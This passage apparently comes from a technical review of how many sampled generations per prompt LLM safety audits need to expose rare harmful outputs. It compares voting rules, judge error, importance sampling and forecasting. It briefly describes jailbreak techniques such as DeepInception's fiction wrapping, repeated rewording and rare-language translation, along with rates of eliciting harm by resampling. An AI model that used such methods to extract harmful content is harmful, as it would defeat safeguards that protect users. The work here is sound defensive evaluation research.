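Requiring two flags in ten generations catches three times as many risky prompts as sampling a single generation, with less than half the false alarms. With f = 1%, one false flag in ten generations is fairly common, but two are rare. A risky prompt is flagged more often, so it is much more likely to get two flags. In this example, the chance that a prompt is risky is 0.3% with one flag in ten, 7% with two, 62% with three and 97% with four. An operator with limited time for review could therefore start with the prompts that have the most flags.

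Raising the threshold can work even better than requiring two flags. If the scores follow the normal curves described earlier, the operator can raise the threshold until ANY of 10 produces the same 4,262 false alarms as 2 of 10. ANY of 10 then catches about 727 risky prompts, compared with 587 for 2 of 10. The stricter threshold catches more because it uses how high each score is, whereas counting flags reduces each score to a yes or no. However, if a guard model's scores are nearly all zero or one, counting flags loses little information and may be the only practical way to control false alarms.

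The rules in the table suit different questions. The ANY rule is for checking whether a prompt can elicit harm at all, at least if the harm rate is not far below 1/k. An m-of-k rule is for finding prompts that elicit harm more often than some chosen rate, and the majority rule is for finding those that usually do. The all-k rule is for checking whether a prompt elicits harm every time. *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, a guide to testing AI agents, similarly distinguishes the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds from the chance that all k do. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) apply the all-k rule to jailbreaks, counting one as successful only if all k verdicts are harmful.

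The all-k rule works well only if the detector has very high recall and the prompt produces harmful answers consistently. If every answer to a prompt is harmful and the detector has 90% recall, the chance of ten flags in ten is 0.9^10, or 35%, so the rule would clear most of the prompts it is supposed to find.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) illustrates the same trade-off outside safety. It tests a method that replaces a model's majority answer to a question only if enough of eight further responses agree on another answer. When those responses came from running programs, raising the requirement from five to six reduced the number of right answers made wrong from 0.67 per 100 questions to zero, while corrections fell only from 2.81 to 2.59 per 100. But when the further responses came from more accurate models, raising the requirement from five to all eight cut corrections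 from 9.04 to 0.52 per 100. The best m depends on how often the responses agree when they are right.

### Why majority voting hides rare harm

As k grows, the share of a prompt's generations that the detector flags approaches q, so a majority vote will flag the prompt if q is above one half and clear it if q is below. The risky prompts in the example have q = 0.188. The chance that the detector flags most of such a prompt's generations falls from 19% with one generation to 9% with three, 5% with five and 1.5% with nine, so each increase in the budget makes the majority rule worse at finding risky prompts.

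A better detector hardly helps. Even if it made no mistakes, the chance that a majority vote flags the prompt would be 20% with one generation, 10% with three and 6% with five, because most of the answers are harmless. With the example's detector, a majority vote over many generations clears every prompt whose harm rate is below 55%. If the detector's recall were below one half, the vote would clear even a prompt whose answers were all harmful.

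Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, adding voters makes a majority vote more reliable if each voter independently has a better than even chance of being right, and less reliable if each has a worse than even chance. A generation from one of the example's risky prompts gives the right verdict on whether the prompt can elicit harm only 18.8% of the time.

Majority voting works well when the aim is to find a model's usual answer and the model is usually right. On *SafeLawBench* (2025), a benchmark of multiple-choice safety questions, voting improved average accuracy for 18 of 20 models. One of the less accurate models did slightly worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) summarises similar findings from mathematics and programming, where voting accuracy levels off well below the share of problems that the model solves at least once. In some mixtures of easy and hard questions, more votes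 can lower overall accuracy, because they help on questions the model usually gets right and hurt on those it usually gets wrong. An audit for rare harm resembles the hard questions, because the answer it is meant to find is in the minority.

### When the detector repeats its mistakes

The false alarm figures so far assume that every harmless prompt has the same chance of a false alarm on each generation. But a detector may be reliable on most prompts and repeatedly wrong about a few, such as harmless questions about poisons. Suppose it wrongly flags half of the generations from 2% of harmless prompts and never flags the rest. The average false alarm rate is still 1%, but the ANY rule with ten generations raises about 20,000 false alarms a day, compared with 96,000 in the original example.

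Requiring a second flag then achieves almost nothing, because a prompt that triggers one false alarm usually triggers several. The 2-of-10 rule still raises nearly 20,000 false alarms, compared with 4,262 when all harmless prompts are alike. An operator cannot use the average f to tell which situation applies. To learn how a rule behaves at k = 10, the operator has to run harmless prompts ten times each and count how many the rule flags.

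Judging the same text several times provides even less independent evidence. Larsen's judge sometimes gave identical text different labels, but in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, drawing fresh reasoning from the guard model changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text. If such a guard wrongly flags an answer, asking it again will usually produce the same mistake.

### Judges under repeated sampling

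The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much the choice of judge can matter when k is large. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, unchanged and 100 times each, and counted a request as a success if the judging procedure found a harmful answer among the 100. The procedures gave very different results:

| How the answers were judged | Requests counted as successes |
|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase in at least one answer | 100% |
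| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 model with a scoring rubric | 50% |
| Informal manual review | about 42% |

None of the three automatic procedures counted any successes when the model answered each request once. Some answers that passed the keyword check were incoherent text that repeated words from the request. The manual figure is also rough, since it rests on one person's judgment, but it agrees fairly well with the rubric.

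Small error rates could produce gaps of this size. Suppose that 42% of the requests did elicit harm, and that a judge never missed harm but wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers. With 100 answers per request, it would flag at least one answer for 79% of requests. The classifier's 80% may not have come from false alarms, since the procedures may define success differently and the classifier was applied to only one answer per request, which a separate scoring model had selected. But a judge can look accurate on individual answers and be badly wrong about which requests elicit harm.

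The same paper has a more extreme case with a budget of only four, in which an attack translates a request into four languages that are rare in training data and keeps the most promising response. Keyword matching counted the attack as successful in 96.0% of cases, and the rubric in 2.7%. In 31 of 50 selected responses from Vicuna, the model had merely translated the request back into English. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attack with a lower true success rate can receive a higher reported one, because a judge's error rates vary with the kind of response.

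Human labels confirm that many flags are wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. On a subset balanced between truly harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance on average. This probably understates their accuracy on ordinary output, because the selection left out the plain refusals that are easiest to classify. But it is still a reason for caution about the ANY rule, which gives most weight to the responses that a judge wrongly flags.

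The paper also shows how false flags can distort comparisons between attacks. One of the five attacks drew up to 10,000 responses per request, so the judge had many chances to flag one wrongly. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers corrected for the share of flags that were right.

Combining several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. When all the other judges had misjudged a response, the remaining one was much more likely than usual to be wrong. Agreement can still be useful. In a blind human audit reported in *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), 14% of the responses flagged by one judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by another and 88% of those flagged by both.

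*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 20% of flags are right and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five flagged responses is harmful is 67%. But if the judge flags all five for the same mistaken reason, the extra flags add no evidence of harm, and a person would have to read at least one of the responses to discover the mistake.

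## Experiments with one to twenty generations per prompt

Two studies recommend drawing about three generations per prompt. Luo and Gowda drew up to five and found that the amount of harmful behaviour observed rose most over the early generations. Larsen drew 20 and found that three responses usually gave the same verdict as all 20. The two studies are not independent arguments for the same budget, because they measured different things and neither compared a detector's accuracy at different budgets.

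### How Luo and Gowda arrived at three

Luo and Gowda took their prompts from *JailbreakBench*, a benchmark by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) that pairs 100 requests for harmful content with 100 harmless requests on the same topics. For example, one harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and the matching harmless one asks about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. Four models answered the prompts, with budgets from k = 1 to k = 5 generations per prompt.

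Three of the models were very small. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct have about 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and distilgpt2 has 82 million, according to its developer, Hugging Face. distilgpt2 is a compressed version of GPT-2 that continues whatever text it receives. It had no training in following or refusing instructions, so it is a poor stand-in for an assistant that a company would want to monitor. The larger Qwen model and the fourth model, Gemma, produced harmful outputs much less often than distilgpt2 and the smaller Qwen model.

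Luo and Gowda judged the outputs with simple rules, one that checked for signs of refusal and another for harmful or instruction-like content. They combined the k verdicts for each prompt with the ANY rule. They acknowledge that such judges are imperfect but report no comparison with human labels.

Rules like these can be badly wrong. Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 300 responses that three experts had labelled. A judge that looked only for stock refusal phrases agreed with the experts' majority 56% of the time and counted 64.2% of the acceptable responses as jailbreaks. Llama 3 70B, with suitable instructions, agreed 90.7% of the time. Luo and Gowda's rules were probably more accurate than the phrase-matching judge, because they also checked content and because plain refusals are easier to label than the jailbreak attempts that made up most of the 300 responses. But even a low error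 rate could have distorted the results for Gemma. If the rules wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless outputs, they would flag about 2% of harmless prompts at k = 3, which is the entire share of positive cases reported for Gemma.

The observed success rate rose with k, but the gains shrank as k grew. Luo and Gowda therefore recommend k = 3 as "a useful balance between computational cost and coverage".

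### How well the data support a plateau

Diminishing returns alone cannot justify a budget of three generations per prompt, because an at-least-once rate always has them. A researcher who recommends stopping at three has to show that the gains have become small by then, which requires enough successes to measure them.

At k = 3, Luo and Gowda had 16 successes on distilgpt2 and four on Gemma. The table shows what the counts would be at other budgets under two very different sets of harm rates that produce the same count at k = 3. In one set, every prompt that can elicit harm does so half the time. In the other, many prompts have harm rates close to zero, so the count grows in proportion to k.

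| Model and assumed harm rates | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| distilgpt2, all at 0.5 | 9.1 | 16 | 17.7 |
| distilgpt2, all close to zero | 5.3 | 16 | 26.7 |
| Gemma, all at 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Gemma, all close to zero | 1.3 | 4 | 6.7 |

On distilgpt2, a curve that levels off and one that keeps climbing in a straight line differ by nine successes at k = 5, so an experiment of this size could distinguish them. On Gemma they differ by about two. A single new success between the third generation and the fifth would fit either curve, so the Gemma data cannot show which is correct. Luo and Gowda also warn that the estimates become unstable when harmful outputs are rare. Their evidence for a plateau is therefore strongest for distilgpt2, which has no safety training, and weakest for Gemma, which resembles the models operators deploy.

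An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows that the gains within five generations can be large on a somewhat bigger model, Vicuna 7B. They attacked it with DeepInception, a template that wraps a harmful request in layers of science fiction. A model-based judge counted 32% of 50 requests as successes with one response each, and 66% with five. If every request had the same harm rate of 0.32, five responses would have succeeded on 85%, so the requests evidently differed in how easily they elicited harm. False alarms by the judge may also account for some of the increase. Two budgets are too few to locate a plateau, but the experiment does show how much a comparison between attacks can depend on the number of responses. Another attack, which has the model reword the request repeatedly, scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request and 16% with up to five. It beat DeepInception under the original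 budgets of 25 and one but lost badly when both had five, although the smaller budget also gave the rewording attack fewer starting points.

### The detector results at k = 3

Luo and Gowda also tested whether a detector could recognise the successful jailbreaks. Their main detector used TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", which turns a text into a list of word scores. In its basic form, the score of a word is

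(number of times the word occurs in the text) × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word)

so a word scores highly if it is frequent in one text and rare in the others. A logistic regression then learned a weight for each word or short phrase from labelled examples. To judge a new output, it added up the weighted scores and converted the sum into a probability.

The detector did better than chance, but not by much:

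| Model | Successes | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| distilgpt2 | 16 | 0.702 | 0.180 |
| Gemma | 4 | 0.670 | 0.051 |

Most of the fall in PR-AUC reflects the lower base rate, although Luo and Gowda take it as evidence that better safety training makes harmful outputs harder to detect. Gemma's four successes at a positive rate of about 2% imply roughly 200 cases, which fits the benchmark's 200 requests. If distilgpt2 also had 200 cases, its base rate was 8%. PR-AUC was then a little over twice the level of random guessing for distilgpt2 and two and a half times that level for Gemma, so these figures give no sign that the detector became worse at ranking harmful outputs above harmless ones.

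The samples are too small to compare the two ROC-AUC values. With 200 cases, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.85 for distilgpt2 and 0.38 to 0.96 for Gemma. The Gemma interval includes 0.5, so the detector may have done no better than chance on Gemma.

Luo and Gowda then trained the detector on one model's outputs and tested it on another's. A detector trained on the smaller Qwen model reached a ROC-AUC of 0.95 on the larger one, the best result of any pair, but only 0.52 on Gemma. A detector trained on Gemma reached 0.60 on the smaller Qwen, and one trained on distilgpt2 scored between 0.62 and 0.82 on the other models.

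Luo and Gowda conclude that detectors transfer partly, and best within a family of models, which is plausible because related models produce similar phrasing. But the 0.82 came from testing on Gemma, where it exceeds the 0.670 in the table above. Training on distilgpt2 may have given the detector more examples of harmful text, since distilgpt2 had four times as many successes. The difference could also be due to chance, as Gemma had only four positive cases.

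Of the 50 phrases with the largest learned weights towards a harmful verdict, none referred to harm, and 32% were typical of instructions, such as "start by" and "here are". The detector flagged a refusal to write a threatening message because the refusal went on to list sources of help. It could also miss harmful text written in other styles. Only three of the 16 successes on distilgpt2, and one of the four on Gemma, contained any of four typical instruction phrases.

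Sampling more generations does not fix this kind of error. If a model habitually refuses a certain request and then lists helplines, the detector can make the same mistake on each further refusal. The detector may also miss every harmful answer to a prompt if those answers are written as stories.

The second detector, the inconsistency detector, was a simplified version of the method in *NegBLEURT Forest* (2025). Luo and Gowda report that it had higher recall and many false alarms but give no figures for either, so the trade-off cannot be quantified.

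They report detector scores only for k = 3, but they conclude that a few extra generations improve detection as well as estimates of vulnerability. The at-least-once rate supports the claim about vulnerability, to the extent that the judge is reliable. Testing the claim about detection would require also scoring the same detector at k = 1 and k = 5, against labels that do not change with k. Without that comparison, the study cannot show that accuracy levels off at three generations, or even that three are better than one.

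### Larsen's test of agreement

Larsen asked how many responses an evaluator needs to find out what a model usually does with a prompt. The 876 prompts were direct requests from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks, without any jailbreak attached. Each model gave 20 responses to each prompt, from five runs at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1).

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen then took smaller samples from the 20 responses and checked how often the most common label in the sample (refusal, partial answer or compliance) matched the most common label among all 20.

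| Responses sampled | Agreement with the 20-response majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% |
| 20 | 100% |

Larsen describes the majority label as the ground truth and concludes that testing each prompt once misclassifies about 7.5% of prompts. "Misclassifies" is too strong, because the 92.5% agreement figure measures the model's consistency. With one sampled response, expected agreement is the average share of a prompt's responses that carry its majority label. It would be just as high if the judge labelled every response wrongly in the same way.

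The table is also partly circular, because the smaller samples come from the same 20 responses that supply the reference. Agreement at 20 is 100% by construction, and a sample of ten makes up half of its own reference. The effect is clearest for a prompt that a model refuses exactly half the time, where there is no usual behaviour to discover. If the responses are independent and ties are broken at random, a single response would still agree with the majority of the 20 about 59% of the time, and the majority of ten responses would agree about 73% of the time. With a fresh set of 20 as the reference, both figures would be 50%.

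The bias in the overall figures is probably small, because the responses to most prompts are far from evenly split. But the bias is greatest on prompts with more evenly split responses, which are also where the gains from larger samples come from. A fairer test would compare each sample with the majority of a separate set of responses.

### Temperature changes the answer

The pooled figures mix four temperatures, but a service normally runs at one, so they don't describe any service a user would meet. When Larsen held the temperature fixed, one response agreed with the majority 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at a temperature of 1. Three responses reached only about 95% at the higher temperatures. In the 2026 revision, Larsen therefore recommends one response for greedy decoding, three at low temperature, more at higher temperatures and ten when an evaluation pools several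 temperatures. The abstract explicitly rejects a single threshold for all these cases, but the conclusion still advises "at least N=3".

The circularity is worse at a fixed temperature, where each prompt has only five responses. For a prompt with even odds of a refusal, the majority of three responses would match the majority of the five that include them 81% of the time. The 95% figure at higher temperatures therefore somewhat overstates how well three responses work.

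The effect of temperature also depends on the model. The share of prompts whose five responses received more than one label rose from 4.9% under greedy decoding to 12.6% at a temperature of 1 for Gemma 3 12B, and from 12.0% to 18.4% for Qwen 3 8B. Both increases were much smaller than that for Llama 3.1 8B. Larsen computed the agreement figures only for Llama, so the recommended sample sizes may not suit the other models.

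### Inconsistent judges

Some of the apparent inconsistency came from the judge. Larsen looked at prompts for which greedy decoding produced the same text all five times. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge used to compare the four models, gave mixed labels to the identical texts for one of 643 such prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and nine of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B. Those nine are a ninth of the 81 Qwen prompts whose label changed under greedy decoding. The judge could account for a larger share, since it can also give different labels to texts that differ by only a word or two.

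The judge ran at a temperature of 1, which probably contributed to this noise. Greedy decoding would remove most of it, but the judge could still be consistently wrong. Larsen's other judge, Llama 3.1 70B, used greedy decoding, and it gave mixed labels to Llama 3.1 8B's responses on 32% of prompts across the 20 settings. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, the figure was 27.3%. The difference of almost five percentage points is about as large as the gain in agreement from sampling ten responses instead of one.

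Reviewing the cases where a label changed can alter a result considerably. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* examined whether processing requests in batches changes a model's refusals. Of 63 apparent changes selected for review, only 17 were real changes in behaviour. An evaluator who reports how often a model's behaviour varies should therefore have someone read at least a sample of the cases where the label changed.

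### Why the two recommendations answer different questions

Larsen counts a sample as successful if it reveals what the model usually does, while Luo and Gowda count it as successful if it reveals harm that the model can produce, however rarely. The copyright prompt from Larsen's experiment, which the model complied with in three of 20 responses, shows how much these aims differ. In the table, refusals and hedged answers count as harmless, and each sample is drawn at random from the 20 responses.

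| Responses sampled | Sample's majority verdict is "harmless", as for all 20 | Sample contains at least one compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% |
| 3 | 95% | 40% |
| 5 | 99% | 60% |
| 10 | 100% | 89% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

Three responses are enough to establish that the model usually does not comply with this request. But 60% of the time, a sample of three includes no harmful response, which the 95% in the middle column does not show. An evaluator needs 12 of the 20 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

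A higher temperature can call for fewer samples if the aim is to find occasional failures, or more if the aim is to identify the model's usual answer. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, drew 100 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Broadwater reasoned that occasional failures appear sooner when outputs vary more, so fewer samples should be enough at high temperature. Larsen recommends more samples at high temperature, because greater variation makes the usual answer harder to identify.

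Broadwater's argument assumes that failures become more common as the temperature rises. In the first phase of that study, they rose from about 5.5% of responses at a temperature of 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. In Larsen's experiment, however, outright compliance was least common at a temperature of 1. The two studies used different models and prompts, and Broadwater counted some responses as failures even though they fell short of outright harm. An auditor looking for rare harm would do better to measure how temperature affects the model being tested than to assume the effect.

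Larsen's data also give a rough idea of how much harm an audit of three responses would miss. At least one of the 20 responses complied in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model. For these combinations, an attacker would need a median of two attempts to obtain a compliant response, and 69% would yield one within five attempts. Most of the harm found with 20 responses was therefore easy to find. In the remaining 31%, an attacker would need more than five attempts on average. At most three of the 20 responses complied in each of these combinations, so a sample of three would miss the harm at least 60% of the time.

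These figures, including the median of two attempts, count a combination only if harm appeared within 20 responses, so they leave out the prompts with the lowest harm rates. The other 87% of combinations produced no compliance in 20 responses, which puts the 95% upper limit on each one's harm rate at 14%.

Larsen's advice to use voting for high-stakes decisions also makes sense only for finding the usual answer, since majority voting hides rare harm.

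### Comparing models with few generations

Evaluators also use small samples to rank models by safety. In the main part of the study, Broadwater compared four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20B, on about 225 prompts. The models looked similar with three responses per prompt at temperature 0, as in a conventional benchmark, but their failure rates differed substantially with the larger samples. Broadwater concludes that evaluations with three or fewer responses per prompt can hide important differences between models.

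Two of the three larger samples also used a higher temperature, which may have made the models differ more regardless of the number of responses. Only the comparison between three responses and 100 at a temperature of 0 isolates the effect of sampling more. Three responses per prompt give an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, but they are a weak basis for deciding which individual prompts are unreliable.

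A single response per prompt can rank models in the wrong order, even under greedy decoding. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes two runs of the same four model versions on the same 200 prompts, each with one greedy response per prompt. One run gave 14, 25, 11 and 20 unsafe responses. The other ranked the models differently, with a low rate of unsafe responses for a version trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. That low rate did not appear in the first run or in an evaluation with eight responses per prompt.

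The settings apparently did not change between the runs. At most one response in 100 was identical across them, and the rest typically shared their first 400 to 500 characters before diverging, as we would expect from small rounding differences. The judge was consistent when it labelled the same text twice, but this could not prevent the change in ranking, because the second run produced different text. Testing whether a ranking of models is stable therefore requires new responses, since scoring saved ones again only tests the judge.

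## Measurements with hundreds to thousands of generations per prompt

A sample of three or even 20 generations will usually miss harm that a prompt produces once in a thousand attempts. Researchers have drawn up to 10,000 generations per prompt to measure such rare harm, and have developed statistical methods meant to get the same information from fewer.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

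Angell and colleagues sent five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for testing refusals, without any jailbreak. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at a temperature of 1, for a total of more than 15 million answers. A small language model fine-tuned as a judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

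| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the count rose from about 5 requests to about 232. The two columns also differ in temperature, but that cannot explain most of the rise. In a separate test on 100 of the requests, sampling each request 100 times found harm for only 11% of them. If most of the requests counted in the 74% had harm rates of 1% or more, this test would have found harm for far more than 11%, so most of those rates must be below 1%.

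The ranking of the models depends on the number of samples. Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen 2.5 7B until about 1,000 samples per request, and more after that. In the test with 100 samples, Llama answered 11% of requests harmfully and Qwen 17%. Qwen therefore seems to have more requests with fairly high harm rates, which probably makes it the more dangerous model when a request is asked only once, but an attacker who can ask 10,000 times would be more likely to get a harmful answer from Llama.

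A harm rate also applies only to the exact wording sampled. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more persuasive, and some harm rates changed by several orders of magnitude. For each request, they then sampled 100 new answers to the rewording they had estimated to be the most harmful. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 61% of these rewordings, compared with 11% for the original wordings. Users will phrase the same request in many ways, so even a precise estimate from thousands of samples of one wording may not hold for the others.

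### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. The auditor draws answers from a proposal model that produces harmful answers more often than the target model does, then corrects the estimate for the difference between the two models. Angell and colleagues used altered versions of the target model as proposals, choosing one that gave harmful answers more often but otherwise stayed close to the original.

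Let P(x) be the probability that the target model gives answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the proposal model gives it. If the auditor draws k answers x_1, …, x_k from the proposal model, the estimated harm rate of the target is

p ≈ (1/k) Σ h(x_i) × P(x_i) / Q(x_i)

h is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 if not. The ratio P/Q is the answer's weight, so a harmful answer that the proposal model gives a thousand times as often as the target model does counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal model can produce every harmful answer that the target model can.

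Suppose the target gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the proposal once in ten. 500 ordinary samples from the target have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers. The same number from the proposal would include about 50. If each of those has a weight of 0.001, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000, with a typical error of about 13%. Ordinary sampling would need about 555,000 answers to be as precise.

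The actual savings are much smaller, because the weights are far from equal. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matched their large ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that it could estimate harm rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The weight of an answer is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens, so small differences multiply. If the target is 5% more likely than the proposal to choose each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 17,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the proposal model rarely produces a kind of harmful answer that is relatively common in the target, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. Occasionally such an answer will turn up with an enormous weight, and the estimate will be far too high.

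A monitor that sees only text cannot use importance sampling, because computing a weight in the formula requires the probability that the target model assigns to each token of the answer. The method that Angell and colleagues used to build the proposal also requires the model's learned parameters. A company can meet both requirements with its own model, but an outside auditor who has only an ordinary API has to use repeated sampling.

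### How well importance sampling has been tested

The reference values that Angell and colleagues used are least reliable when harmful answers are rarest. An estimate of one in 10,000 from 10,000 ordinary samples is based on a single harmful answer, and its 95% interval runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. Agreement with such a value is therefore weak evidence that another estimate is accurate. The comparison also left out requests for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answers. Some of the published estimates are as low as about five in a trillion, which 10,000 samples could not confirm.

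A later test by other researchers was less favourable. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, ran the method on Llama 3.1 8B five times with 1,024 samples per run, using requests from three categories of harm. The last column gives the typical error from averaging five runs of ordinary sampling with 1,024 samples each.

| Category | Harm rate in 10,000 ordinary samples | Average importance sampling estimate | Error | Typical error of ordinary sampling |
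|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 31% | 9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 44% | 7% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 129% | 28% |

At these harm rates (0.25% to 4%), importance sampling apparently did worse than asking the model 1,024 times. The test is small, and the reference value for illegal goods comes from only 25 harmful answers. Importance sampling also helps least at such rates, because ordinary sampling finds the harm fairly quickly. Angell and colleagues saw this pattern when they measured sycophancy and made-up facts, with the method having a larger advantage for sycophancy, which was rarer. But an auditor does not know in advance which requests have high harm rates, so it makes sense to begin with a few hundred ordinary samples and use importance sampling only where those contain no harmful answers.

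Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that draws every token from the original model. The software pauses the answers at several points during generation and groups similar ones. It then copies answers in sparsely filled groups and discards some in crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. This directs more of the budget towards unusual answers. In the test above, the method's errors were 14%, 16% and 26%, much lower than those of importance sampling but not clearly lower than the typical errors of ordinary sampling. Another test used a much rarer event, a toxic continuation of a children's story, with a probability of about one in 80,000. The best version of the method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling in that test, while a version with a poor grouping rule was less efficient.

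One advantage of this approach is that the samples remain useful if the definition of harm changes. After Liu and colleagues widened their definition of toxicity, importance sampling with the old proposal model missed much of the newly included text and underestimated the new rate by 58%. Their own method was off by 1% to 14%, depending on the grouping rule. Companies revise their safety policies, so an auditor who plans to reuse old samples has a reason to draw them from the original model.

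Methods for still rarer events exist, but researchers have tested them mainly on events that are easier to verify than harm. Yang and colleagues point out that the method of Angell and colleagues needs examples of harmful answers to build and tune the proposal model, which are hard to obtain if harm is very rare. Their own method doesn't need such examples. They tested it on more than 300 events with known probabilities, such as the appearance of particular tokens, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Even so, 95% of repeated estimates fell, on average, within about a factor of 16 of the true probability. This may be precise enough to tell one in a billion from one in a million, but not to compare two similar models.

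### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

An auditor who sees only text can still forecast what a larger sample would show. SABER, the method of Feng and colleagues, does this for the at-least-once rate, using the Beta model of how harm rates vary between prompts. The auditor makes n attempts on each request and counts the successes. The software then finds the values of α and β that make those counts most likely. If R_n is the share of requests with at least one success in n attempts, the forecast for a larger number N is

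R_N ≈ 1 − (1 − R_n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose 60% of requests have shown harm after 100 attempts and α is 0.4. Increasing the attempts to 1,000 multiplies the 40% still clean by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4. This leaves 16% clean, so the forecast is that 84% of requests will have shown harm. Starting from the observed rate makes the forecast less dependent on the Beta model, which is used only to estimate the change after the first 100 attempts.

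Feng and colleagues tested this formula on 159 HarmBench requests with 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts from random subsets of 100. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that assumed requests with no success in 100 attempts would never have one. In one case the true rate was 75.2%, and the forecasts were 74.3% with SABER and 63.4% with the baseline.

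SABER's worst forecast was 82.5% for a true rate of 88.6%, in a combination that only marginally passed a statistical test of the Beta model. Two other combinations failed the test, but their forecasts were off by only 0.5 and 2.3 points. The forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 cases and too high in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which is more dangerous in a safety forecast than overestimating.

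The same data suggest how to divide a fixed number of attempts among requests. With about 800 attempts, the average error was 3.0 points for 80 requests with ten attempts each, about 3.4 points for 159 requests with five, and 3.5 points for 40 requests with 20. With about 8,000 attempts, the division hardly mattered, and the error was between 2.1 and 2.3 points. Ten attempts per request can therefore give an auditor a useful forecast of the curve for a whole set of requests, even though they are nearly useless for judging any single request with a low harm rate.

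SABER's results may not carry over to a monitor that resends an unchanged prompt. Each attempt in these experiments used a new variation of the request, and the attempts were jailbreaks, so the true rates at 1,000 attempts were all above 70%. The forecasts also extended the observed range only tenfold. Feng and colleagues describe a version of their statistical model that allows for requests with a harm rate of zero, but a small sample can't distinguish these from requests with a rate of one in 100,000. They have released the method as a Python package, so it is easy to try.

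### Estimating how often a model fails

Broadwater used intermediate budgets of 20 to 100 responses per prompt to estimate how often each prompt leads to a failure. In a calibration phase with one small Gemma model, the average failure rate was about 5.5% at a temperature of 0 and 7.6% at a temperature of 1. A prompt with a failure rate of 7.6% would produce no failures in three responses 79% of the time. This helps explain why 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure when Broadwater later tested four models with three responses per prompt.

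For most prompts, the estimated failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 responses. Broadwater also reports that estimates started near zero and rose as more responses came in, and concludes that small samples systematically underestimate the risk. That conclusion is misleading because small samples give the correct failure rate on average. However, the estimate for a prompt that fails occasionally will often stay at zero for the first few responses and then jump. Even 50 responses give only a rough estimate for a single prompt. If the true failure rate is 7.6%, the typical error is nearly four percentage points.

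Broadwater drew fewer responses at higher temperatures because the aim was to see at least one failure, whereas Larsen recommends drawing more at higher temperatures to get a stable majority. The table compares Broadwater's aim with that of estimating the failure rate, for prompts that fail at the two average rates from the calibration phase.

| Aim | Responses needed at 5.5% | Responses needed at 7.6% |
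|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing at least one failure | 53 | 38 |
| Failure rate to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence | about 220 | about 300 |

A higher temperature reduces the number of responses needed to see one failure by less than a third. Broadwater cut the budget by much more, from 100 responses at a temperature of 0 to 20 at 0.8. Raising the temperature also increases the number of responses needed to estimate the failure rate. Broadwater observed that estimates took longer to settle at higher temperatures, which is a reason to draw more responses there if the aim is to compare failure rates.

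### Why three can be enough and 100 too few

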